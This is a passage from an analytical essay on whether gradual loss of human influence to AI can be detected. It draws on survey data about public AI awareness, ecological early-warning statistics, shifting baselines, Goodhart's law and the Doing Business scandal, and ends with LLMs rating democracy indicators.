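Driverless cars were the best-known use of AI, although they were not yet part of everyday life in Britain. The least known was assessing benefit claims, where AI was already in use. Press coverage probably explains much of the difference. Driverless cars are easy to photograph, while an automated benefits assessment, like the chronic hunger that Sen described, gives reporters little to show. The use of AI in hiring gets little attention too. In December 2022, about six in ten Americans told Pew they had heard nothing at all about it.

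Even these figures rely on people's own reports. Some respondents probably say they have heard of a use of AI only because it sounds plausible. Pollsters could estimate how many by adding an invented use to the list.

### Six questions about everyday AI

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Pew tested 11,004 American adults with six multiple-choice questions about where AI is used (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). For email, respondents could choose a service that identifies spam, one that sends a message at a scheduled time, one that marks messages as read or one that sorts them by date, or they could answer "not sure".

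Some people will have chosen the right answer by luck. Someone who guesses at random among four options is wrong three times for every time she is right, so the wrong answers show roughly how many of the right ones were lucky:

share who know = share right − (share wrong ÷ 3)

On the spam question, 51% were right and 22% wrong. About 7% were therefore right by luck, which leaves 44% who knew. The last column of the table gives the figures for all six questions after the same correction.

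| Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Not sure | Right, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% | 10% | 22% | 65% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 15% | 20% | 59% |
| Security cameras that spot an unrecognised person | 62% | 16% | 21% | 57% |
| Playlist recommendations | 57% | 22% | 21% | 50% |
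| Spam filters | 51% | 22% | 27% | 44% |

The correction lowers the average score from 3.7 out of 6 to 3.3. It assumes that everyone who got a question wrong was guessing at random, which can't be quite true, because on the spam question 13% chose the scheduled message and only 5% and 4% chose the other two wrong options. If the extra people who chose scheduling believed that it used AI, there were fewer guessers than the formula assumes, and about 47% knew the answer. If they were guessing between scheduling and spam, about as many others will have picked spam by luck, and only 38% knew.

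The test was also fairly easy. The alternatives to the fitness tracker were an ordinary thermometer, a home Covid test and a device that measures oxygen in the blood. Someone who knew nothing about AI could do well by always choosing the option that sounded most advanced, and correcting for random guessing would not remove that advantage.

Thirty per cent of Americans got all six questions right, and 31% got no more than two. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those with no education beyond high school. Men did better than women, but women chose "not sure" more often, so part of the gap may reflect men's greater willingness to guess, as Mondak found for political knowledge.

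Hearing a lot about AI does not ensure that people can recognise it. Of those who said they had heard a lot about it, fewer than half answered all six questions on the test correctly.

Pew found that people who knew one answer usually knew the others, giving the test an internal consistency of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But because no question was hard, the test couldn't distinguish well-informed people from very well-informed ones. Pew's published questions from February 2026 include none of the six, so there is no newer score to compare with the one from 2022.

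### Using AI without calling it AI

The polling company Gallup approached recognition differently, by asking nearly 4,000 Americans in late 2024 whether they had used a product with AI in the past week, and separately which products they had used. Gallup (2025) reported that 36% said they had used AI, while 99% had used at least one of six common types of product that contain it. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media. (Some accounts reverse the main result. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025), for example, reports that 64% said they had used AI, when in fact 64% had not said so.)

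Jones (2025) reports in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* that most respondents recognised that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognised it in maps, weather apps and streaming services. An assistant that talks resembles the AI in films more than a map that chooses a route does.

The gap between 36% and 99% probably overstates how little people know. Gallup's Ellyn Maese told Axios that many people are confused about the difference between an ordinary computer program and "what is truly AI", but that boundary isn't clear to specialists either. A meteorologist who checks a weather app might know how it produces a forecast and still not call it AI. Gallup also had no record of what each person's apps had done that week, and instead assumed that every product of these types uses AI.

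Many people probably don't use the word "AI" for software that ranks, predicts and recommends. Even this makes a loss of influence harder to detect, because software that scores loan applications is more like a recommendation system than a talking assistant.

### The friends who disappeared from Facebook

A much smaller study could check each person's answer individually. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Facebook's News Feed, launched in 2006, uses an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts people see. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend named Sarah had posted something all her friends could see, then asked whether the post would appear in their feed.

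Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered their feed. They believed it showed every post from their friends, and they blamed missed posts on scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough. Some had concluded that friends were deliberately excluding them.

Eslami and colleagues then used a program called FeedVis to show each participant two columns side by side, one with everything the person's friends had posted and the other with only what Facebook had displayed. People who hadn't known about the algorithm were surprised and angry at first, especially when it had hidden posts from close friends and family. By the end of the session, most participants were satisfied with what the algorithm had selected.

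The sample was too small and local to represent all users, and even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. But the study gives rare evidence on how people find out about an algorithm. Only three of the 15 participants who already knew about it had learned from outside sources, such as other people or news articles. Most of the 15 had worked it out themselves, typically by noticing that they saw some friends' posts much more often than others'. Social Science Space dates the study to between April and November 2013, about seven years after the launch of Facebook's News Feed. In this small group at least, outside sources had done little to inform people about a system that most of them used every day.

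Knowing that an algorithm exists also doesn't mean understanding how it works. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, another study of 40 Facebook users, found ten different "folk theories" of how the feed chose its posts, some quite unexpected. A survey that asked only whether an algorithm sorts the feed would not have distinguished between these theories.

### Feeling in control

In June 2025, 57% of Americans told Pew they had not much control or none over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% said they had some, and 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used, up from 55% in 2024, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% weren't sure.

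These answers are useful, but they don't measure how much control people actually have. Before the interview, many of Eslami and colleagues' participants thought they decided what they saw on Facebook because they didn't know about the algorithm and believed they missed posts only through their own scrolling. At a follow-up two to six months later, learning about the algorithm had made participants more active on Facebook and strengthened their overall feeling of control. Facebook had not given them any new power, although some may have gained a little by learning to use its settings.

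Felt control can rise because people have gained influence, learned to use the influence they already had, or failed to notice that they are losing it. It can fall because they are losing influence or because they have just noticed a loss that happened years ago. If felt control in a country stayed high while institutions handed more decisions to AI, it could mean that people hadn't noticed they were losing influence, which is the failure that a measure of epistemic capacity is supposed to detect.

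People can better judge how much control they have when they know which decision is meant. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), some Formula 1 drivers have complained that AI now helps determine how their engines deploy power at critical moments. A driver knows what he used to decide and can tell when the car does something else. Pew's respondents, by contrast, had to give one answer covering their phone, employer, bank and the police.

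The British surveys come closer to this kind of detail, though they ask about concerns and remedies rather than how much control people feel they have. When asked about AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan, 64% worried that professionals would rely on it too much and stop using their own judgement. Overreliance was among the most common concerns across the uses in the survey. 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% wanted information about how AI had reached decisions about them. These respondents evidently understand one way that human influence could decline, even if few of them know where it is happening.

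### Worry without knowledge

Pew's figures don't support the idea that rising concern about AI means people are learning more about it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports how many Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The table compares these figures with the share who have heard a lot about AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
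|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 48% |

Concern rose by 14 points in a year and then stayed level, while the share who had heard a lot about AI kept rising until 2025. Although overall concern was flat, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

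People who knew more about AI were less likely to be worried about it. In Pew's 2022 test, 31% of those who got all six questions right were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those who got two or fewer right.

In Britain, concern about using AI to assess benefit claims rose from 44% in the first survey, in 2022, to 59% in the second. Only 18% of people in the second survey had heard of this use. If the 59% and 18% figures both cover the whole sample, at least 41% of respondents were concerned about a use they hadn't heard of before the survey.

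Their worry may still be well founded, but a measure based on concern can't distinguish justified alarm from a panic like Jedlička's bank run. It could also fall just because people had got used to AI.

Self-rated knowledge has a similar weakness. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think AI does more harm than good also rose over the last year, from 31% to 39%. Both trends might reflect real learning, but Gallup didn't test respondents' knowledge.

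Gallup asked the question closest to gradual disempowerment in another survey, *AI*. In it, 59% of Americans expected AI to reduce the need for humans to perform important or creative tasks, while 38% expected it mostly to take over mundane ones. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably agree with the 59%, but both answers are predictions that nobody can yet mark as correct.

### An answer key that goes out of date

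The correct answers to Pew's test can change, so repeating it every year may not reliably track how well people recognize AI. In 2022, one of the wrong answers was programming a home thermostat to change the temperature at certain times. By February 2026, Pew was telling respondents that some thermostats use AI to learn a household's heating patterns, and 11% of adults said they owned one. The thermostat answer is still strictly wrong, because a fixed schedule doesn't need AI, but someone with a learning thermostat could reasonably choose it over the correct answer, the security camera.

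Suppose that 60% of people know that such cameras use AI, and that ten years later the same people also know that thermostats do. If half of them choose the thermostat as their answer, the score on the camera question falls to 30%. The test would show a fall in awareness even though people had learned more.

The opposite error is also possible. As AI spreads, "yes, that uses AI" becomes the right answer more often, and people who say yes to everything get better scores without learning anything. A test can allow for this by including cases where AI played no part and subtracting the false alarms:

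recognition = share who say yes when AI was involved − share who say yes when it was not

If 80% of people say yes when AI is involved and 50% say yes when it isn't, recognition is the difference, 30 points. If both figures later rise to 95%, recognition falls to zero, because people have learned that AI is common but can't tell where it is used. Pew's format partly guards against this because each question includes three options without AI, but it works only as long as researchers can find such options.

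The meaning of "AI" may also change. Many Americans now think of chatbots first, so fewer people might apply the term to a spam filter than in 2022, even if they understood spam filters just as well. A question that described what the software does, such as "a computer program gives each message a score and hides the ones it judges to be unwanted", would be less affected by changes in how people use the term.

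### How much did the AI decide?

Even an up-to-date answer key wouldn't fix the biggest weakness of these surveys, because recognising AI in a product or an office doesn't show how much it decided. Two benefits offices might use the same software to assess claims, with officials overruling it in 30% of cases at one and 1% at the other. The correct answer to "Does this office use AI?" is yes for both. If the first office gradually became like the second, its officials would lose most of their influence, but the correct answer and the survey's results would stay the same.

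A repeated survey would need a direct question about such a change to track whether the public had learned of it. One version might be "Compared with five years ago, do officials at the benefits office overrule the computer more often, less often or about as often?" As with the Ipsos question about murder rates, respondents would only have to give the direction of change. They would also find it harder to answer correctly just by assuming that AI is everywhere, especially if the survey covered some offices where officials had started to overrule the software more often.

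The questions would need to cover hiring, credit, welfare, policing and news separately, because awareness differed widely between uses in the British results. They would also have to stay comparable as the technology changed. According to Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*, the first British survey covered 17 uses and sampled Great Britain, while the second covered only eight, six of them repeated from the first, and sampled the whole United Kingdom. The six repeated uses can show a trend, but averages over all 17 and all eight would measure different things.

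Researchers can replace outdated questions without losing the trend if they ask the old and new sets together once. Suppose the public scores 66% on the old set and 55% on the new one in the same year. If the score on the new set rises to 58% the next year, that corresponds to roughly 69% on the old one. The conversion is approximate because three points may not represent the same amount of learning on both sets, and errors will build up if researchers replace the questions often.

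Online respondents might also ask a chatbot for the answers. Asking them to promise not to look anything up would help, as it does in surveys of political knowledge. Letting a second group use AI would also be worthwhile, to see whether chatbots accurately describe how much officials still decide.

The most useful finding might be the date when an office began to defer to its software. Researchers could then measure the detection lag, which is the number of years before half the public knew. To find that date, they would need the office's records of what the software recommended and what officials decided. Eslami and colleagues could show people what Facebook's algorithm had hidden by collecting their friends' posts and comparing them with the feed, but a person refused a loan or a benefit cannot make a similar comparison.

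## Can slow change be detected before it is complete?

Catching a change while a benefits office could still reverse it is more useful than working out the detection lag years later. Ecologists also want to catch changes in lakes and fisheries early, and some think that certain systems show statistical warning signs before they change permanently.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A shallow lake tends to be either clear or murky. In a clear lake, plants hold down the mud and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear and lets more plants grow. If fertiliser runs in from nearby farms, the lake may look much the same for years. Eventually the plants can't take up enough of the nutrients, the water turns murky, and the plants die for lack of light. Cutting the fertiliser back to last year's level doesn't bring them back, because new plants can't grow in murky water. The fertiliser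 level at which the lake turns from clear to murky is its tipping point.

In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that such systems change in a less obvious way beforehand. Storms and hot spells disturb a lake, and the closer the lake is to its tipping point, the longer it takes to recover from each one. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

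A one-line model shows how to look for it. Let *x* be how far the lake is from its usual state in week *t*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = φ*x*(*t*) + noise

Here φ is the share of a disturbance that remains a week later, and the noise is the new disturbance that arrives each week, with variance σ². Slower recovery means a higher φ. Each week's reading then looks more like the last one, because the correlation between neighbouring readings, called autocorrelation, equals φ. The readings also spread out more. If their long-run variance is *V*, then φ²*V* carries over from the week before and the noise adds σ², so *V* = φ²*V* + σ², which gives *V* = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²).

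| φ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Share of a disturbance left after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 77% |

The lake recovers more slowly in the bottom row than in the top one, although the weather is no rougher. As φ approaches 1, the variance tends to infinity; *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) shows this with a similar model. The method is attractive because a researcher can use it without knowing where the tipping point is. It requires only a long series of readings, which the researcher can check for rising autocorrelation and variance.

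### Predators in one lake, plankton in nine

The best evidence that this can work outside computer simulations comes from an experiment on a whole lake. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing, though the change had already begun.

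According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, lakes are also where the theory fits best. The review adds the case of a lake whose sediments show that it flickered between clear and murky years before it turned permanently murky.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long monitoring records from nine lakes that nobody had chosen for an experiment, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. They looked separately at the microscopic plants and the tiny animals in each lake, which gave 18 records. Many of these contained abrupt shifts, but only four looked like the passing of a tipping point, in which a gradual change in conditions causes a sudden change that is hard to undo.

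The researchers then tried to predict the shifts from the data that preceded them. They chose the data processing that made the signals work best in the lakes that did change, but most signals still did no better than chance. Signals that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model built for the task did poorly. The records before each shift covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. That is long for ecology and would be very long for most of the social indicators in earlier sections.

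### Collapses that happen by chance

Autocorrelation rose before eight well-known shifts in the Earth's climate in the distant past. Supporters of the method can cite these shifts, but *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why such examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The title refers to a California case in which an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, and the prosecution had gone looking for someone who did. The state's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968.

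Testing warning signals only on systems that collapsed is a similar mistake. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards that threshold. In 266 runs it collapsed anyway, by chance, and many of these runs showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A population that reaches the threshold by chance has to shrink several times in quick succession. Its last readings are therefore unusually far from normal and unusually similar to one another, which is hard to distinguish statistically from slowing down.

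Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signals were misleading even though these populations did collapse, because each was still more likely to recover than to collapse when the forecast was made. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that populations that stray far from normal and then recover can give the same misleading signal.

This selection bias is hard to avoid in history because scholars pay much more attention to societies that fell apart than to those that survived an equally bad century. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a model that explicitly represented the approach to a tipping point. They found no false trend in any of the 266 runs, though they don't consider the model immune to the bias. Experiments avoid the problem because researchers see every case, including those where nothing happens, but nobody can keep a second country for comparison.

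### Changes that give no signal

A system can also change abruptly without warning. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) lists several ways this can happen: a large outside shock, a chance fluctuation, or pressure that builds too quickly for a gradual trend to appear. In other cases the signal is reversed. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems whose variance and autocorrelation fall before they switch, because the range of states they can recover from is getting narrower and steeper. A researcher who expected slowing down would read this as growing stability. So researchers have to establish what class of system they are studying before they look for a signal, as *Early warning signals* (2013) argues.

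Gradual disempowerment may have no tipping point. If officials defer to software in 1% more cases every year, the change is steady, and the theory does not predict slower recovery or wider swings along the way. Sahoo's simulations include a point of no return, and the feedback between domains that Kulveit and colleagues expect could produce one. But nobody has shown that a real institution has a tipping point, so the absence of a warning signal would not be reassuring.

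### From lakes to societies

Some researchers have tried the method on human affairs anyway. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined five American and European stock indices over the last century and found no critical slowing down before the major crashes, though variance did rise. They concluded that the markets had not been near a tipping point, and that increasingly strong random shocks had probably caused the crashes. They warned that rising variance can also give false alarms.

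The results from archaeology are more encouraging. Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan (2016) found warning signals before population collapses in Neolithic Europe, using radiocarbon dates as a measure of population. But a radiocarbon date covers a range of decades or more, which makes neighbouring years look alike whether or not a society was slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) had better data for the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, because tree rings date building timbers to the year. Construction showed signs of slowing down before several of the upheavals in which people abandoned their settlements and ways of building. Researchers study these societies because they collapsed or changed drastically, so Boettiger and Hastings's objection applies to both studies.

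The Pueblo record also runs for centuries. Modern social indicators cover much shorter periods, and RSF's press freedom index has only five annual scores under its current method. Autocorrelation is hard to estimate from so few readings. The standard error of an estimate of φ, its typical error from chance alone, is roughly the square root of (1 − φ²) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of readings. Suppose φ rises from 0.5 in one 20-year period of annual readings to 0.7 in the next. The standard error of the difference is about 0.25, which is larger than the rise itself, so even with forty years of data a researcher couldn't distinguish the rise from chance.

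Missing values and repeated ratings make this worse. Boettiger and Hastings point out that filling in missing values creates artificial autocorrelation. Many surveys of civic knowledge have such gaps because they run only every few years. V-Dem's experts often give a whole period the same rating, which would have a similar effect.

Measuring recovery time directly might be more practical. A ministry could, for example, record how long staff take to clear the backlog by hand each time the software fails. Longer recoveries after similar failures would be a worrying sign even if no tipping point lay ahead.

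### Eleven readings to see a trend

The simpler approach is to ignore the fluctuations and look for the trend itself. Suppose an indicator of human influence runs from 0 to 1 and truly falls by 0.02 a year, while each annual reading is off by about 0.1 in either direction. A researcher fits a straight line through *n* readings. The standard error of its slope is

0.1 × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

By a common convention, she reports a trend once the slope is at least two standard errors from zero. With ten readings, two standard errors come to 0.022, slightly more than the true slope. With eleven they come to 0.019, so she needs about eleven years of annual readings. By then influence has fallen by 0.2, a fifth of the scale.

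Even this is optimistic. The estimated slope is uncertain, so at the eleventh reading she has only a 54% chance of passing the test, and she needs 14 readings for an 80% chance. If half of each year's error carries over into the next, she needs about 14 readings just for roughly even odds. With monthly readings, the slope would reach two standard errors after about four and a half years, if their errors were as large as the annual ones and independent of one another.

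AI changes much faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. At this rate, it grows tenfold between annual readings. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, unlike most office work. But the pace seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would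 make the yearly growth roughly eightfold or thirteenfold.

Time horizons measure what AI can do, and people lose influence only when institutions hand decisions to it, which may take much longer. If institutions did move quickly, the trend would be easier to see, but the damage at the moment of detection would be larger:

| True fall per year | Annual readings needed | Influence lost by then |
|---|---|---|
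| 0.02 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 |

If its score fell by 0.2 a year, a society would discover the trend two years after the first reading, after a drop of two fifths of the scale.

### Early alarms and false ones

A society could get its warning sooner by accepting weaker evidence. In the example of the 0.02 drift, a threshold of one standard error would need only seven readings, but it would also produce more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 societies have each taken eleven annual readings, and human influence is falling by 0.02 a year in 100 of them and steady in the other 900.

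| Slope needed for an alarm | Alarms in the 100 declining societies | Alarms in the 900 steady societies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 86 | 143 |
| 2 standard errors | 54 | 20 |
| 3 standard errors | 18 | 1 |

The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed decline is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the middle row is best, with 66 errors in all. If a missed decline is twenty times worse, the top row is much better, although most of its alarms are false. Gradual disempowerment may be irreversible, which is a reason to choose a low threshold.

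After several false alarms, the public will be slower to believe the next warning, so a threshold that improves detection can also make people less likely to respond. Tracking more indicators also makes false alarms more likely. If a government tracked fifty independent indicators and none of them was really changing, there would still be a 68% chance that at least one showed a decline of at least two standard errors.

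Boettiger and Hastings complain that proposed methods for detecting warning signals hardly ever come with expected error rates, and they found that the rates for common signals could be high even under favourable assumptions. They also note that the results depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many readings to average at a time. An analyst who makes those choices after seeing the data can probably create or remove a warning in almost any series.

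### Baselines that move

Most people judge change by comparing the present with what they remember as normal, rather than by fitting a trend line to data. This comparison can miss slow change when the remembered normal shifts from one generation to the next, which the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 as "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level and measured losses from there. Stocks were lower by the time the next generation started, and that generation took the lower level as normal.

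Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) found the same among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been abundant and were now depleted, the old fishers named five times as many as the young ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a man of 25 can't remember the 1950s. But it means a community can lose its knowledge of a decline as its older members die, even if nobody suppresses it.

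Baselines can also move within a few years. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) matched more than two billion Twitter posts to local weather across the United States. People posted about unusual temperatures when these were new to their area, but much less after a few years of them. They treated the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier as normal. Their posts still became more negative in extreme temperatures, so people still minded the weather even though they remarked on it less. Similarly, the chronic hunger that Sen described caused a lot of suffering but was not reported as news.

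Suppose people judge their influence over institutions in the same way, against a baseline about five years old. If influence falls by 0.02 a year, it will always seem to be 0.1 below normal, which is no more than the error in a single reading. A survey that asked "Do you have less say than you used to?" could get the same mild answer every year until hardly any influence was left. Naming a date in the question might help, but only for people who accurately remember how much say they had then.

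People may also change what they count. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues (2018), participants judged whether dots ranging from very purple to very blue were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even after a warning or when they were paid to be consistent. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. If decisions by officials became rarer, people might begin to count weaker examples, such as an official who clicks "approve" on everything the software recommends. The number of "human decisions" would then fall less than human influence did. This is a guess from laboratory tasks, but a fixed written definition with worked examples would be a simple precaution.

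### Did the lake freeze?

How a trend is charted affects whether people see it. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes experiments in which participants saw climate data for a town and rated how much climate change had affected it. Some saw a chart of temperatures, and others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both charts reflected the same underlying trend, according to PreventionWeb's *how clear and simple data visualizations bring climate crisis home*. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. They also thought the town's temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The results were similar with data from real lakes.

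NOMIS Foundation (2025) reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations across 799 participants (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). So the average person who saw a yes-or-no chart rated the impact higher than about two thirds of those who saw a continuous one. The researchers attribute this to the run of "frozen" followed by mostly "not frozen", which looks like a sudden break even though the climate has changed smoothly. The yes-or-no chart therefore works partly by creating an illusion, which is tolerable if the trend is real but risky otherwise.

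A yes-or-no record also loses information, since a winter that barely froze counts the same as a bitter one. In the example of the 0.02 drift, a researcher with only yes-or-no readings would need two or three more years to find the trend. It therefore makes sense to keep the full figures for analysis and use the simpler chart to inform the public.

The obvious chart for a benefits office, showing whether officials overruled the software at all in a given month, could fail to show a large decline. If a large office handled 1,000 claims a month and the share overruled fell from 30% to 1%, officials would still overrule about ten a month, and the chart would very likely read "yes" throughout. It would be better to chart whether officials overruled at least one claim in ten. Someone would have to choose that threshold before the decline began and keep to it.

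## Do indicators stay reliable once governments are judged by them and AI helps to produce them?

Suppose a benefits office has to show that its officials overrule the software on at least one claim in ten. Its managers could meet the target by telling staff to change the payment date on a tenth of claims and let every refusal stand. The reported rate would look good, but officials would have no more influence over who receives benefits than before.

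Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe this problem. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave his law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further, arguing that the more a society bases decisions on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In our benefits office example, the number becomes less reliable and staff also waste time on payment dates.

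Governments that act for show can make an index much less accurate. Suppose, as a simple model, that each country's score is the sum of its real openness and whatever it does purely for show, and that the two are uncorrelated. If openness has a variance of 1 across countries and show has a variance of 0.25, the score's correlation with real openness is 1 ÷ √1.25, or 0.89. If aid money then starts to depend on the score and the variance of show rises to 4, the correlation falls to 0.45. If every country added the same amount of show, the ranking would not change, but all the scores would rise, and a country that had become less open could appear to have improved.

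### Three data points for China

Governments cared a great deal about the World Bank's Doing Business report, which scored how easy a country's rules made it to start a company, get credit, pay taxes and so on. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* describes how the report grew from 5 indicators and 133 countries in the 2004 edition to 12 indicators and 190 countries in the 2020 edition. One of the report's aims from the start was to create demand for reform, so the competition between countries was intentional.

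The competition changed what governments did. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) showed in an experiment that the ranking influenced how professional investors saw a country's opportunities. They also described how several Indian agencies worked together to improve India's position. The Indian government rejects RSF's press freedom index, but it took this ranking seriously. In a later version, Doshi and colleagues conclude from media coverage and regulatory data that the ranking prompted states to change their rules, though they note that questions remain about its accuracy and about what countries gave up for a high rank.

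New rules don't always change much for businesses. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition of Doing Business to 63rd in the 2020 edition, but the report collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities could raise the whole country's score. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the report's estimates of how long procedures legally took with the times firms in many countries reported, and found that the estimates were a poor guide to firms' experience.

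The data themselves were also vulnerable. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the World Bank's board, describes how a new draft of the ranking in October 2017 put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. Chinese officials had already complained repeatedly that the 78th place ignored their reforms. At the time, the World Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital.

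Staff first tested adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th, but managers ruled it out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have helped other countries too. A small group then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They found three, including one about a Chinese law on secured loans, whose effect experts disagreed about. The changes added almost a point to China's score and moved it up seven places, back to its previous rank.

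According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, became directly involved in the effort to boost China's ranking. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (niepelt.ch, *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing. They also found that two years later, after a check confirmed that Jordan's figures were right, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country.

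Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events justified his earlier concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

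Staff moved China seven places without inventing any numbers, by choosing the more favourable of two defensible judgements three times. Indices of press freedom or deliberation consist almost entirely of such judgements. RSF and V-Dem are under less pressure because they don't need capital from the countries they rate, but that pressure could grow if lenders or trade negotiators began to use a score for epistemic capacity.

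### Can a language model replace V-Dem's experts?

Having AI produce the ratings might protect them from human pressure and moods. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B V-Dem's exact questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. The models saw only the country's name and the year, with no documents to consult. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test on 53 indicators with three newer models: JEV, which chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text; GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model; and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download.

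| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Average difference from V-Dem | Same code as V-Dem | Same code, where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

These results are respectable for models not adapted to the task, and most of the wrong codes were only one step away from V-Dem's. But GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, and Llama rated 97% of them higher. Both models came close to V-Dem in countries where its experts agree with one another, which tend to be rich democracies such as Denmark. They differed most from V-Dem in poorer and less democratic countries, where a good second opinion would be most useful.

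Averaging the scores from GPT-4o and Llama removed most of the difference from V-Dem's experts. This worked because one model scored lower than the experts and the other higher, which researchers couldn't have known in advance. The three newer models all score lower. Averaging them would leave a gap of about 0.14, and because they agree with each other, researchers might wrongly conclude that the experts were too generous.

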